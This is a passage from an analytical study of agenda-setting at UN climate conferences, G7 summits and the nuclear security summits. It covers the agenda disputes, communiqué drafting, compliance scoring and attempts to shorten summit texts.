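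Keeping an inactive item takes up only one line of the agenda. A government that agrees to delete it gives up a claim it may want to revive or trade later and gets nothing in return.

### Balance

Negotiators also judge an agenda as a whole by its "balance", which means giving similar weight to different countries' concerns, above all cutting emissions and adapting to climate change, and making room for finance, technology and capacity building. A government that finds a draft unbalanced can delay its adoption. In 2016 the African Group and other developing countries thought the agenda of the body working out the Paris rules focused too much on emissions, and the dispute lasted until governments negotiated a new one. Allan and Bhandary note that such bargaining can produce an item that no earlier decision called for.

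It is usually easier to balance an agenda by adding a subject than by removing one, since removal needs the consent of whoever wanted it. Demands for balance therefore tend to lengthen agendas. They also lead governments to bargain over items, because a government can refuse to adopt an agenda that includes another's preferred subject until its own is added.

Governments that object to an agenda item don't have to explain why or identify themselves. At COP23 in 2017, the Like-Minded Developing Countries (LMDC), a group that includes China, India and Saudi Arabia, wanted an item on what governments had promised to do before 2020. The Democratic Republic of Congo wanted one on pledges by companies, regions and cities. *COP 23 agenda adopted, pending consultations on two items* (Ajit and Raman, 2017) reports that the president, Frank Bainimarama of Fiji, found no consensus on either item and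 adopted the agenda without them. When the proposers asked which governments had objected, Bainimarama named none, repeated that there was no consensus, and sent both subjects to consultations.

Countries sometimes stop opposing an agenda item because refusing it has become too embarrassing. An early version of the agenda for COP27 in 2022 had no item on money for loss and damage. Vulnerable countries and campaigners demanded one, and the rich countries signalled that they would not block it. The conference then agreed on a fund. The fund's report was an agenda item at COP31, so the subject now returns by mandate.

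### Two days in Bonn

The two permanent advisory bodies meet in Bonn each June to prepare for the November conference, and they adopt their own agendas by consensus. For June 2025 they already had more than 50 agenda items, plus more than 30 events that earlier decisions required, according to Reccessary's *Bonn climate talks* (2025). A month earlier, Brazil, the incoming president of COP30, had asked governments not to add "potentially contentious new agenda items", as e-mc2.gr's *Bonn Bulletin* reported.

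Two weeks before the opening, Bolivia proposed two agenda items on behalf of the Like-Minded Developing Countries (LMDC). The first concerned Article 9.1 of the Paris Agreement, which obliges developed countries to provide money for climate action in developing ones. The second concerned trade measures that countries adopt on their own in the name of climate policy. The main measure at issue was the EU's carbon border adjustment mechanism, a charge on certain imports based on the emissions from making them.

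Chatterjee and Raman (2025) give a day-by-day account in *UNFCCC Subsidiary Bodies commence work after delayed start*. They blame the developed countries, but their description of the final deal matches the independent one in Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Daily report for 17 June 2025* (2025).

Heads of delegation began bargaining on Sunday 15 June, a day before the official start. By then the G77 and China, a bloc of 134 developing countries, had adopted both proposals. On Monday the opening session did not convene until about 9.30 in the evening. The EU said it could accept a finance item only if it covered the second and third paragraphs of Article 9 as well as the first, and helped to merge other finance items. Bolivia refused, because the first paragraph is a legal obligation and the second is voluntary. On trade, the developing countries had offered to withdraw their item if the record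 stated that related issues "will" come up under other items, but the EU wanted the record to say "may". The chairs suspended the session.

Azerbaijan, which still held the conference presidency, brokered a deal on Tuesday. The finance item came off the agenda. In exchange, the chairs of the two bodies would hold consultations on Article 9.1 and report back in November, and a separate item remained possible. The trade item became a footnote to an existing item on helping workers and communities affected by the move to clean energy, and the footnote used the word "will". The opening session resumed 45 minutes before the end of the working day, and delegates adopted the agendas. Simon Stiell, who heads the UN climate secretariat, said negotiating them had taken 30 hours.

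Neither Article 9.1 nor trade measures became an agenda item, but both were given time for discussion. By November the chairs had collected several options on Article 9.1, including an agenda item or a work programme, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin (2025). COP30's cover decision was the first to mention trade measures. It also created a yearly dialogue on trade at Bonn from 2026 to 2028, the trade publication OGN reported, though the LMDC had wanted a recurring agenda item.

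COP31 adopted its agenda on the first day, after a late meeting of the heads of delegation the night before, and dealt with proposed items in much the same way. It again left trade off the agenda, though the chairs of the advisory bodies would invite suggestions for the next dialogue. Governments reached no consensus on adding an item on tripling the money for climate adaptation. Comoros withdrew its proposal for an item on sustainable diets. Two proposals on mountains led to consultations by the presidency and research dialogues in 2027 and 2028. The need for consensus kept the formal list from growing that day, but in return governments agreed to consultations and dialogues, which take up delegates' time but aren't counted as agenda items.

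### Ways round the agenda

The president of a conference can get a subject into the results without an agenda item. In 2012 governments adopted a decision on gender, which had no agenda item. In 2019 the Chilean presidency championed the ocean and put it in the cover decision. Allan and Bhandary point out that if another government suggests a subject for the cover decision, others may object that it isn't on the agenda, whereas the presidency has some power to raise new matters.

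Subjects that enter this way tend to stay. Gender appeared on the agendas from 2013 and had its own item at COP31. Bonn now hosts an annual two-day dialogue on the ocean.

Governments have also used the cover decision to return to the founding subject, emissions. By 2021 few emissions items remained on the agendas, but at COP26 in Glasgow that year, governments used the cover decision to create a yearly meeting of ministers on cutting emissions before 2030 and to call for stronger national targets for 2030.

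Some governments would like to close this route. In Antalya, Chatterjee and Kung report, one developing country asked the presidency to end the practice of cover decisions. Others said they would refuse any text that included voluntary initiatives. Their main concern was Brazil's roadmap for moving away from fossil fuels, which COP30 had not agreed to. One negotiator suggested that the presidency issue a declaration in its own name instead. Without cover decisions, hosts would have fewer chances to add pet subjects, but governments would also lose the means they used in Glasgow.

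The "action agenda" consists of voluntary pledges by governments, companies, cities and others, and needs nobody's consent. The UN groups the pledges under six themes. Countries and organizations also run pavilions at the venue, where they hold talks and exhibitions on any subject they choose. These arrangements take some pressure off the formal agenda, because a government can promote a cause by launching an initiative instead of bringing it to the negotiations.

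Voluntary pledges can divert attention from the negotiations, and nobody has to keep them. Still, at COP31 the action agenda served the founding subject better than the formal talks did. *Strengthening climate multilateralism for a new era of delivery* (Stiell, 2026) credits it with a major boost to electrification from countries that make up about half of the world economy. Carbon Brief also found that growing coalitions of countries supported the fossil fuel roadmaps that negotiators could not agree to mention.

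### From 2,000 people to 90,000

About 2,000 people attended the first conference in 1995, according to Devex's *The power and pageantry of the COP presidency*. Later figures are not all comparable, because some count the people who registered and others count those who collected a badge at the door. In Dubai in 2023, nearly 100,000 people registered and a little over 80,000 collected a badge. The figures for 2025 come from Carbon Brief's *Which countries have sent the most delegates to COP30?* (2025), and those for 2026 from its *Which countries have sent the most delegates to COP31?* (2026).

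| Conference | People | What the figure counts |
|---|---|---|
| COP1, Berlin, 1995 | About 2,000 | Attendance |
| COP28, Dubai, 2023 | More than 80,000 | Attendance |
| COP30, Belém, 2025 | More than 56,000 | Provisional registrations, in person |
| COP31, Antalya, 2026 | 92,934 | Provisional registrations, in person |

Most people who attend the climate conferences do not negotiate. National delegations accounted for 18,812 of those registered for Antalya, and even those delegations include many people who never speak in a meeting. The host country registered 14,285 guests, compared with 1,324 host-country guests on the final list for Belém. Hosting is a chance for a country to show itself off, so hosts have little reason to keep the conference small.

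The growing agenda has affected the talks more than the growing attendance has. More subjects mean more meetings at the same time. At COP20 in 2014, an observer counted at least 17 in progress at once, excluding closed sessions. Brazil sent 1,994 people to Antalya and could cover everything, while Trinidad and Tobago, an island state, sent four, who had to choose which meetings to attend. A wide agenda therefore favours large delegations, although small, vulnerable countries asked for some of the newer subjects.

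Gongloff (2026), in *Do we really need 92,000 people at a climate conference?*, suggests paring the event down drastically. That would save money and hotel rooms but probably not change the outcome much, since Belém had far fewer registrations than Antalya and governments could not agree on fossil fuels at either. It might also reduce the outside pressure on the talks. Allan and Bhandary attribute some of the newer subjects, including the rights of indigenous peoples, partly to the persistence of civil society groups.

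### Temporary bodies with short agendas

Governments have contained the agenda best when they set up a temporary body to write one agreement. They did this in 1995 for the Kyoto Protocol, and later for the deal they hoped to reach in Copenhagen and for the Paris Agreement. Each body kept its agenda short while it was negotiating and worded the items broadly. Governments have no reason to fight on the first day over an item that doesn't name a result.

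The temporary bodies also kept their agendas fixed by suspending their sessions whenever they could, instead of adjourning them. After an adjournment, the next session has to adopt an agenda, and every government can reopen the list, whereas a suspended session resumes later with the agenda it already had. The body that wrote the Paris Agreement numbered its meetings by session, so 2-9 and 2-10 were both parts of its second session. Delegates could meet for months under one agenda while the permanent bodies' agendas grew.

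Using broad headings did not reduce the number of issues, and negotiators needed extra meetings to get through them all. The body set up for Copenhagen was supposed to finish in 2009, but it was busier after that conference failed than before. When it closed in 2012, some of its unfinished work went to the permanent bodies, whose agendas grew. A short agenda also has to be agreed only once, and the body that worked out the Paris rules had its fight over balance at the start.

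Even so, these bodies spared delegates much argument over agendas. They could do this because each had one text to produce and was expected to finish, so a government that failed to get an item on the agenda could still hope to get its subject into the final text. The annual conference has no such text, which is probably why nobody has managed to run it the same way.

### Is the wider agenda drift?

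Defenders of the newer subjects answer the charge of drift by arguing that climate adaptation and loss and damage belong on the agenda because governments did not cut emissions in time. Evidence from outside the talks supports them. The World Meteorological Organization found that 2024 was the warmest year on record, about 1.55°C above the average for the second half of the nineteenth century. Stiell puts future warming at around 2.6°C if governments carry out all their present pledges, against well over 4°C without UN cooperation. Governments have therefore prevented part of the warming and will have to live with the rest. The agenda changed along with the founding problem. Climate adaptation entered with technical talks on coasts, and loss and damage followed when it became clear that planning could not prevent all the harm.

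This defence explains less of the agenda than it seems to. Allan and Bhandary's database has only 28 entries for loss and damage, against 224 for "response measures", the side effects of climate policy on countries that depend on selling fossil fuels. Rising temperatures don't explain the response measures item, which would have more to deal with if governments cut emissions faster. The same is true of trade measures. Both subjects are on the agenda because the treaty promised to consider the countries concerned, and because those countries can withhold consensus.

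A more serious criticism is that the wider agenda lets governments that want money block talks on emissions until they get it. The 30 hours in Bonn were also not spent on emissions. But the main obstacle to emissions cuts has been disagreement about emissions. COP31 adopted its agenda on the first day and still could not agree on fossil fuels two weeks later. *Bonn climate talks* (Gabbatiss and Lempriere, 2026) reports that the June 2026 meeting in Bonn failed on both scaling up emissions cuts and money for climate adaptation, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that newer subjects are crowding out emissions.

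An agenda limited to emissions would also have driven away most participants. Many governments attend for finance and climate adaptation, because their countries emit little but are badly affected by climate change. The wider agenda takes more time and strains small delegations, but a narrower one would probably have led to the same dispute in a shorter meeting.

### Proposals for reform

On 3 December 2026, eleven days after COP31 closed, Stiell announced changes in how the secretariat works. It will treat the conferences as steps in a strategy lasting several years and work more systematically with the past, present and next presidencies. It also wants its advice to shape each presidency's priorities and negotiating strategy more directly. Stiell calls COP32 in Ethiopia an important test. The main advantage of the changes is that they need no new rules, but this also limits them, since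 the secretariat still cannot remove an item or overrule a host. The Straits Times' *UN climate body sets out reforms after collapse of COP31 talks* (2026) notes that the changes keep consensus, which some had demanded be dropped.

Another proposal would connect the action agenda with the negotiations. Climate Group's *From Belém to Antalya* describes a platform of willing governments, led by troikas of presidencies, where countries would compare their climate plans and the difficulties of carrying them out. It could start quickly because it would need no formal mandate. But the developing countries that refused to include voluntary initiatives in the Antalya text would presumably object as soon as anyone tried to bring the platform's results into a formal decision.

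Campaigners also want to change who hosts the conferences and who attends. The University of Leeds' *Hope and hard lessons* records calls for a new way of choosing presidencies, after several conferences in oil states that restrict civil liberties. It also records calls for conflict-of-interest rules to limit the presence of fossil fuel officials. But regional groups choose the hosts by consensus, so a new rule for choosing them would need the agreement of the countries it excluded.

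The most radical proposal is to replace consensus with majority voting. Down To Earth's *Are UN climate summits a waste of time?* argues that consensus is too slow and notes that most UN meetings use majority voting. Consensus kept the fossil fuel roadmap out of the COP30 decision. Voting would also let a majority remove dead items and add new ones, so the agenda might change faster without getting shorter.

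Governments have never agreed on a voting rule. One version of the draft would allow votes on emissions but not on finance, and the other would do the reverse. Rich countries are a minority and could expect to lose votes on finance, while oil exporters could expect to lose votes on emissions, so each side has a reason to prefer no rule to the other side's version.

It is unclear who would have won a vote in Antalya. Chatterjee and Kung report that the EU claimed the support of 130 countries for the fossil fuel roadmap, about two-thirds of the parties, and that the groups opposed to it add up to more than 100. The two figures cannot both be right. Even a successful vote would not have obliged the losing governments to cut anything, because each government writes its own national plan.

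Goodfellow (2026), in *The Pacific COP that wasn't*, reports that Peru raised the voting rule in Antalya, and the unfinished item on decision-making carries over to Ethiopia. The treaty allows amendments by a three-quarters vote, so governments could in principle break the deadlock by adopting Papua New Guinea and Mexico's proposal over a minority's objections, though they would still have to ratify it. But they would first have to agree by consensus to take it out of abeyance.

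## Negotiating the final text

A G7 host can raise a subject without anyone's consent, so the members do most of their bargaining over the communiqué. At a climate conference, a government can keep a subject off the agenda on the opening day, but a G7 government has to wait for the host's draft. By then it is usually easier to ask for another paragraph than to remove one.

### From the first draft to the last night

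The presidency's officials write the first draft and send it to the other sherpas, who reply with changes. The sherpas then go through the text line by line at a series of meetings. When a government disputes a phrase, the drafters put it in square brackets, sometimes with a rival version beside it, and come back to it later. A government may keep disputing a phrase it cares little about, hoping to trade its agreement for a concession elsewhere.

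Summit texts grow during final negotiations even when the host wants a short one. The G8 Research Group's *Draft Communiqué* (1998) is a leaked draft for that year's Birmingham summit, dated 26 April, three weeks before the leaders met. After the introduction, its table of contents lists sections on the economy, jobs, crime and the "millennium bug" in computers. The final text, printed in Disarmament Diplomacy's *G8 Summit Communiqué* (1998), also has a section on weapons of mass destruction. India's nuclear tests of 11 and 13 May may explain the addition.

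Sherpas have only a few ways to resolve a bracketed phrase. They can delete it, though the government that proposed it may then hold up something else. They can add a sentence to balance it, or leave the subject to the chair, who can publish a summary that nobody else has to sign. Or they can weaken the wording, often just by changing the verb. The Global Governance Program's *Compliance Coding Manual for International Institutional Commitments* (2026), which Toronto researchers use to count G7 promises, classifies "commit" and "pledge" as promises, but usually not "welcome" and "urge", while "support" depends on the context. A government that dislikes a paragraph can often accept it once "commit" has become "welcome".

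The G7 foreign ministers' meeting in Quebec in March 2025 produced a trade of this kind. According to Deccan Herald's *G7 diplomats reach deal on joint statement for ministers to approve*, the drafters replaced the promised security "guarantees" with "assurances" to back a truce in Ukraine, but kept a warning that Russia would face further sanctions if it refused a ceasefire. Soft wording can cause trouble later. Bayne and Putnam attribute the collapse of the 1990 compromise on farm trade to its ambiguity.

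Officials often settle the last disputed passages overnight. *Have the G7 or G8 Leaders Ever Agreed Not to Issue a Communiqué?* (Koch 2017) reports that governments have frequently negotiated until a few hours before publication. In a Policy Magazine interview, *Recovering G7 Sherpa Sen. Peter Boehm on Trump*, Peter Boehm, Canada's sherpa for the 2018 Charlevoix summit, recalled years of negotiating "all through Friday nights."

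Charlevoix also showed that a leader does not always accept what the sherpa has agreed to. The communiqué had 28 paragraphs, which officials would have negotiated and submitted to the leaders only at the very end, after President Trump had left, according to a Lowy Institute commentary. Global News reported that the Canadian prime minister, Justin Trudeau, had kept a "back pocket" statement of his own in case Trump blocked the text. After Trudeau announced that everyone had agreed, Trump withdrew American support in a tweet, but the Canadians released the documents anyway. In *Former G7 Sherpa Peter Boehm's Kananaskis De-Brief*, Van Dusen reports that Boehm later listed "an evident lack of high-level sign-off" among the lessons of dealing with the American team.

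### A toy example with seven members

Suppose seven members are writing a communiqué on their founding subject, and each wants to add one paragraph about something else. In this example, with invented numbers, a member gains 3 points from its own paragraph, which it can show to voters at home. It loses 0.3 points from each paragraph another member adds, because its officials have to check the wording and then live with it.

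If all seven paragraphs go in, each member gains 3 from its own and loses 0.3 on each of the other six, so it ends 1.2 ahead. Under consensus, any member can veto any paragraph, but a veto saves only 0.3 and invites the paragraph's sponsor to veto the member's own, which is worth 3. So nobody objects, and all seven go in.

This sum leaves out the founding subject. Suppose that each extra paragraph also lowers every member's total by 0.25, because leaders and officials have less time for the problem they set out to solve. Seven paragraphs then take another 1.75 from each member, leaving everyone with a net loss of 0.55. Each member still wants its own paragraph, because it gains 3 from that paragraph and loses only 0.25 from the reduced attention to the founding subject. The lost attention affects all seven members, and no sherpa is responsible for counting it.

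If the members agree to allow only two extra paragraphs, then by their own count, which leaves out lost attention, the two who get them gain 2.7 each and the other five lose 0.6 each. The group's total gain falls from 8.4 to 2.4. With lost attention included, the group loses 1.1 under the cap and 3.85 without it. Allowing no extra paragraphs would be better still, but members are more likely to accept a cap of two if they trust that their own turn will come.

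The cap does harm if the attention lost to each extra paragraph is worth less than about 0.17 per member, because the extra paragraphs are then worth having.

The example also helps explain which subjects get into the text. Suppose one paragraph, perhaps on climate change, sets one member back by 2 instead of 0.3. That member would end up 0.5 worse off and would rather have no communiqué, so the others have to soften the paragraph or drop it. Harmless subjects go through easily, while disputed ones shrink or become vague.

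If the final text were capped at two subjects, governments would compete for the two places. They could also evade the cap by combining several subjects in one paragraph, or by moving the rest into annexes and ministers' statements. G7 governments have often done this when they tried to write shorter texts.

### The G7's texts since 1975

The fullest record is a table in *The G7 Evian Summit's Strong Performance* (Kirton 2026), an assessment for the G7 Research Group. Each row below except the last covers one round of hosts, from France to Canada. The compliance score is the researchers' estimate of how far members kept a sample of their promises in the following year.

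| Summits | Average words | Average commitments | Commitments scored, whole period | Average compliance score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1975–1981 | 2,526 | 41 | 7 | 54% |
| 1982–1988 | 3,408 | 36 | 10 | 43% |
| 1989–1995 | 6,446 | 56 | 19 | 67% |
| 1996–2002 | 10,880 | 106 | 131 | 73% |
| 2003–2010 | 23,677 | 238 | 224 | 77% |
| 2011–2018 | 12,109 | 231 | 230 | 78% |
| 2019–2025 | 14,833 | 341 | 179 | 87% |
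| 2026 | 9,161 | 172 | None yet | Due in 2027 |

The Rambouillet declaration had 1,129 words and 15 commitments. The longest set of documents, from Sea Island in 2004, had 38,517 words, and the 2023 Hiroshima summit produced the most commitments, 698. The growth was not steady, as the leaders at Camp David in 2012 issued only 3,640 words.

Economic policy, the founding subject, took up 52% of the text in 1975 but has had little emphasis since the early 2000s, according to Aslam (2026) in *G7 performance on macroeconomic policy*. Climate change reached 35% of the text in 2023, according to *G7 France: The Évian Summit* (2026), a collection of articles published for this year's meeting. The climate text that year was roughly nine times as long as the whole Rambouillet declaration.

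The text on the economy, the founding subject, did not get shorter, though. The Evian summit of June 2026 issued a 1,299-word statement on economic growth, which was longer than everything the leaders wrote in 1975 but made up only 14% of the words issued at Evian. Word counts can't show whether the members gave the economy less thought.

### What the compliance scores measure

For each summit, the Toronto researchers choose about 20 commitments, aiming for important ones that reflect the range of subjects covered. Each member gets +1 for keeping a commitment fully or almost fully, 0 for partial compliance or work in progress, and −1 for failing to act or doing the opposite. The researchers average these scores and convert them to percentages, with +1 becoming 100%, 0 becoming 50% and −1 becoming 0%.

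The *2025 G7 Kananaskis Summit Final Compliance Report* (Van Nieuwstadt and Goheen, 2026) applied this method to the most recent summit Canada hosted. One of the 20 commitments was to write a roadmap for trade in critical minerals, the metals needed for batteries and electronics. France, Germany and Japan got −1, and the other five members, including the European Union, got 0. The average was −0.38, which converts to 31%. This percentage is a score, not the share of the promise that members kept, and none of them had fully kept it. Across all 20 commitments the average was 80%, ranging from 65% for Japan to 95% for the EU.

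The scores have several weaknesses, most of which the researchers state themselves:

- **Few early cases.** Only about 35 of the 800 scored commitments date from before 1996, and Kirton notes that they were largely about climate change. Other scholars who scored more of the early commitments found much higher compliance. One of their methods, by von Furstenberg and Daniels, used only the economic communiqué, as *G8 Summits and Compliance* explains. The rise from 54% to 87% may therefore owe a lot to the choice of cases.
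- **Small samples.** The 94% for Hiroshima rests on 25 of the 698 commitments. The rulebook lets researchers take into account whether information is available and whether members can act within a year, which probably favours easier promises.
- **No need for cause and effect.** Under the Global Governance Program's rules, a government that fulfils a commitment by chance can still score as compliant. On the other hand, a member scores −1 if the researchers find no evidence either way.
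- **No credit for ambition.** Two of the Kananaskis commitments that scored 100% were to "continue to work" with poorer countries on infrastructure and to strengthen border management, which governments would surely have done without a summit. Juricevic (2000), in *Compliance with G8 Commitments*, proposed a separate five-point scale for ambition, which starts by asking whether a commitment changes the status quo.

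The published figures also vary. Van Nieuwstadt and Goheen give 90% for the 2021 and 2022 summits, while Kirton's table has 86% and 85%.

The average compliance score is a poor measure of drift, mainly because it weights every commitment equally. None of the 20 commitments from Kananaskis concerned growth, inflation or unemployment, so a score of 80% is no evidence about the founding subject. Aslam finds that compliance on macroeconomic policy has been consistently high. However, economic commitments now fill much less of the text.

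### Three attempts to write less

John Major, Britain's prime minister in the early 1990s, wanted "concise final communiqués that reflect the issues actually discussed", according to *The Documentation of the G7/G8 System* (1998). The same paper describes a mismatch between communiqué and discussion at the 1989 Paris summit, where the environment took up almost a third of the text, although a senior official said the leaders had discussed it only briefly, over a working dinner.

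Three later hosts tried a new format, and their texts were much shorter than the previous year's. The table uses Kirton's word counts. The drop was larger at Muskoka, Canada, in 2010, from 31,167 words to 7,161, and at Camp David in 2012, but both times the next summit's texts were much longer again.

| Summit | What the host changed | Words the year before | Words at the summit | Words afterwards |
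|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birmingham, 1998 | Leaders met without ministers, on three themes | 12,994 | 6,092 | 10,019 in 1999; 38,517 in 2004 |
| Biarritz, 2019 | A one-page declaration | 11,224 | 7,202 | 795 in 2020, when the leaders met online; 20,677 in 2021 |
| Kananaskis, 2025 | Short statements on separate subjects | 19,795 | 6,140 | 9,161 in 2026 |

#### Birmingham

Tony Blair's change at Birmingham went furthest because it altered the meeting as well as the text. Foreign and finance ministers had always accompanied the leaders. In 1998 they met in London a week earlier, and the leaders met alone, with a short list of themes announced in advance. *Impressions of the Birmingham Summit* (Bayne 1998) reports that the foreign ministers dealt with 17 regional issues, only two of which the leaders took up again. The leaders' main declaration was ten pages long, about half the usual length.

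But the ministers had issued 41 pages the week before. Bayne thought the format a success but saw a drawback in "an ever-expanding G8 apparatus", with more expert groups and special meetings. Much of the work had moved to people below the leaders, and fewer outsiders would read the results.

A shorter agenda did not bring the leaders back to the founding subject either. Jobs was the theme closest to the founders' worries about unemployment, but the leaders discussed it only briefly, over lunch, and their declaration added nothing to what ministers had prepared. They spent most of their time on international crime and debt relief for poor countries.

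Still, Bayne (2003), in *G8 Performance from Birmingham to Evian and Beyond*, argues that the new format revived the leaders' ability to strike deals. At Kananaskis in 2002, President George W. Bush wanted the others to match up to $10 billion of American money for cleaning up nuclear and chemical weapons material in Russia. The Europeans and others wanted $1 billion more for debt relief, a figure that American finance officials had resisted. The leaders agreed to both. Like the Bonn bargain of 1978, the deal joined two subjects that separate groups of ministers would otherwise have handled.

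Bayne also thought that members had become worse at keeping their promises. The Toronto scores don't clearly support this. They were 72% and 63% for the two summits before 1998, and ranged from 68% to 87% for the summits of 1998 to 2002. Bayne's examples came from development, where campaigners watch closely, and 20 or so commitments a year are too few to settle the question.

Blair told Parliament in December 1998 that Germany would follow the new format the next year (Hansard, 1998). Leaders continued to meet alone, a practice Bayne called "firmly established" in 2003, but the short text did not last. From 2002 to 2006, according to Koch, the host issued a summary of the discussion instead of a communiqué. This removed the only document whose length anyone watched, and the leaders still agreed many separate documents. *G7/8 Documents by Type, 1975–2024* (Warren and Koch, 2025) lists six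 for 2002, 14 for 2003 and 19 for 2004, the year with the most words on record.

#### Biarritz

France tried again after the quarrel at Charlevoix. President Emmanuel Macron, a former sherpa, started from "a blank sheet of paper" instead of a negotiated draft, according to Agence Europe's *A final declaration developed in an innovative way*. The leaders and their sherpas wrote the declaration together in the closing session, which lasted more than an hour. Boehm approved, telling Policy Magazine that a few agreed initiatives were better than a communiqué "full of lowest common denominators".

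The single page got the attention, but Warren and Koch count eight agreed documents at Biarritz, including ones on Africa, digital policy and women's rights. The host also issued two chair's summaries, one on inequality and one on climate, biodiversity and oceans, which needed nobody else's consent. Even counting all of these, the leaders wrote about a third fewer words than the year before and made 71 commitments, down from 315. The pandemic and a change of American president then brought back the long communiqué, and by 2023 the leaders were making more commitments than ever.

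#### Kananaskis and Evian

Trump's return to office in 2025 made a long communiqué impractical again. Before the Kananaskis summit, Boehm thought the leaders would not reach consensus on one, according to Policy Magazine's *Former Sherpa Peter Boehm on the Kananaskis G7*. Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney had the leaders agree to short statements on separate subjects, so that a dispute over one would not block the others. They agreed to seven, none of them about Ukraine, according to The Hill Times' *Rocky Mountain constraints*. Carney put the wording on Ukraine in the chair's summary and said that all the leaders had accepted it.

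These texts were short, but they covered subjects outside the founding agenda. Of the 150 commitments at Kananaskis, 70 were on artificial intelligence and quantum technology. The leaders also issued the G7's first statement on wildfires.

Macron used the same method at Evian. In *Press conference by M. Emmanuel Macron, President of the Republic* (2026), he announced nine statements, which he called "all unanimous". Together they had 50% more words than the Kananaskis texts, but less than half as many as the 2024 texts. The longest was on critical minerals. The others dealt with partnerships with poorer countries, growth, children's safety online, drug trafficking, Ebola, geopolitical issues, cancer and migrant smuggling. Ministers had already issued a long series of texts between April and June, including seven declarations on the environment. IDDRI, a French research institute, called this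 "A G7 on steroids".

Almost none of Carney's subjects reappeared in the Evian statements, whereas at the G20 subjects accumulate from host to host. Separate statements seem to make it easier to drop a subject, because no one has to delete a familiar paragraph from a standing text. They make it equally easy to add one, and a text on cancer was a first for the G7. So far the short format has lasted for two summits, both attended by Trump, and the United States hosts in 2027. The format has yet to be tested under an American president who likes long communiqués.

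### Does a short text narrow the agenda?

A long communiqué can cover many subjects and also hide disagreement. The German scholar Maull, quoted in *The Documentation of the G7/G8 System*, described "ever longer, broader and more non-committal communiqués" that hid real disputes by dwelling on points of consensus. The French analyst Defarges argued that people would read shorter declarations more carefully, which would make them more binding.

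The recent short texts also hide disagreement by omitting disputed subjects. At Evian the leaders made no commitments on climate change. Focus 2030, a French development group, attributes the disappearance of climate and gender equality from the texts to American influence. The leaders also made no commitments on tariffs, although the United States had raised tariffs on all the other members twelve days before the summit. For a group founded to deal with economic problems, that is a larger omission than the missing paragraph on gender. When members write by consensus, they leave out the subjects that divide them, which may include the one the group was founded to address.

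A subject can also be missing from the text because the leaders chose to discuss it without writing anything down. They discussed artificial intelligence with the heads of the leading companies in what Kirton calls a vigorous session, but their only commitments on it concerned children's safety. Macron nevertheless told reporters that they had agreed to work on common standards for the most advanced models, with a ministers' meeting to follow in September. The summit's nine statements are therefore an incomplete record of its agenda.

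Macron got the founding subject into the Evian texts. His first priority had been the imbalances between countries that export too much and countries that borrow too much. The statement on growth contained 16 commitments, fewer than the statement on cancer. Soumaya Keynes of the Financial Times, whom Kirton quotes, complained that "the topic got kicked to the G20". China objected to the wording on it there in September.

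Even a single agreed sentence can hide a disagreement. The Kananaskis chair's summary stated that the leaders were "resolute in exploring all options to maximize pressure on Russia". When van Nieuwstadt and Goheen scored the members on that sentence a year later, Canada, the EU and the four European countries got +1, Japan got 0 and the United States got −1.

There is good evidence that the leaders discussed fewer things in only one of the three attempts, Birmingham, where the host cut the agenda and the number of people in the room before anyone shortened the text. The later hosts mainly changed how the leaders wrote up their discussions, which was reasonable because the hosts wanted to keep the group together. The Atlantic Council, an American think tank, took the lack of a communiqué at Kananaskis as a sign of deepening divisions, which a long communiqué would not have resolved.

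A host can use a chair's statement to show where members disagree, as the United States did when it recorded China's objections at the G20 finance meeting. G7 hosts have rarely done this to one another. At Halifax in 1995, several leaders complained about Russia's war in Chechnya and France's decision to resume nuclear tests. The chairman's statement did not mention Chechnya, and none of the summit's public documents mentioned the French tests.

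## Keeping a series on one risk: the nuclear security summits

Like any G7 host, the Americans who planned the nuclear security summits needed a joint text that every government could accept, and such texts tend to be weak. They therefore put much of their effort into pledges that individual governments could make without the others' consent. They also limited the meetings to one subject, keeping nuclear material away from terrorists, and the four summits stayed close to it from 2010 to 2016.

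### One subject, about 50 countries

In Prague in April 2009, President Barack Obama announced an effort, starting with a summit, to secure all the world's vulnerable nuclear material within four years. Laura Holgate, who had worked on securing the former Soviet Union's nuclear material in the 1990s, joined the White House staff that summer to design the meeting and went on to lead the American preparations for all four summits. Holgate recalls in *The Nuclear Security Summits* that she began with a thin file and the question of what results would justify bringing together "presidents, prime ministers, and kings".

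Terrorists who want to build a nuclear bomb need highly enriched uranium or separated plutonium. Making either takes a large industrial effort, so they would almost certainly have to steal the material. Governments can stop them by guarding the existing stocks, which total about 2,000 tonnes. Experts already knew how to do this. In the White House's *Press Briefing by Ben Rhodes, Deputy National Security Advisor for Strategic Communications*, Gary Samore, the American sherpa, compared it to guarding gold in banks. Holgate's team thought that governments lacked the political will to pay for it, so they wanted leaders to take part as well as technicians.

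The team deliberately left out the other big nuclear questions. Holgate argued at a discussion in October 2010 that other institutions already dealt with disarmament, the spread of weapons to more countries and the peaceful use of nuclear energy (EastWest Institute, *Building on the Nuclear Security Summit*, 2010). The narrow subject also made it easier to invite India, Israel and Pakistan, which have nuclear weapons but have not signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). The treaty does not mention nuclear security, as Fitzpatrick and Pandza point out in *Maintaining High-Level Focus on Nuclear Security* (2012), so the three could attend as equals.

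The guest list grew during the planning. In Suzuki's interview *Nuclear Security Policy of the Obama Administration* (2018), Holgate describes a memo from Obama's election campaign that first proposed a meeting of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and later added "other interested countries". The White House then aimed for 20 to 25 countries, but 47 took part in the first summit. Holgate's team wanted countries from every continent, with and without nuclear weapons, and with large and small nuclear industries. The participants held more than 98% of the world's weapons-usable uranium and plutonium.

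The Americans set up the summits outside the United Nations so they could choose the guests and the procedure. In the UN's disarmament talks in Geneva, one country can block progress for years, and Pakistan was then holding up a treaty to stop the production of bomb material. The summit communiqués still needed consensus, but the White House did not invite the governments most likely to object, such as Iran and North Korea.

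### House gifts and gift baskets

The Americans asked each leader to bring a "house gift", a pledge that one country made on its own, such as giving up its highly enriched uranium, ratifying a treaty or paying for training. Officials in Washington worked out the most useful thing each country could do, and American diplomats then lobbied for it and sometimes offered technical help. Samore told reporters that the Americans had used the summit "shamelessly as a forcing event", because no leader wants to arrive empty-handed.

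About 30 countries brought house gifts in 2010. One of the American gifts was to invite the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear agency, to organize a security review at a research reactor in Maryland. Until then, governments had tended to see these reviews as help for countries with weak security. Britain and France also invited reviews, and requests from other countries increased.

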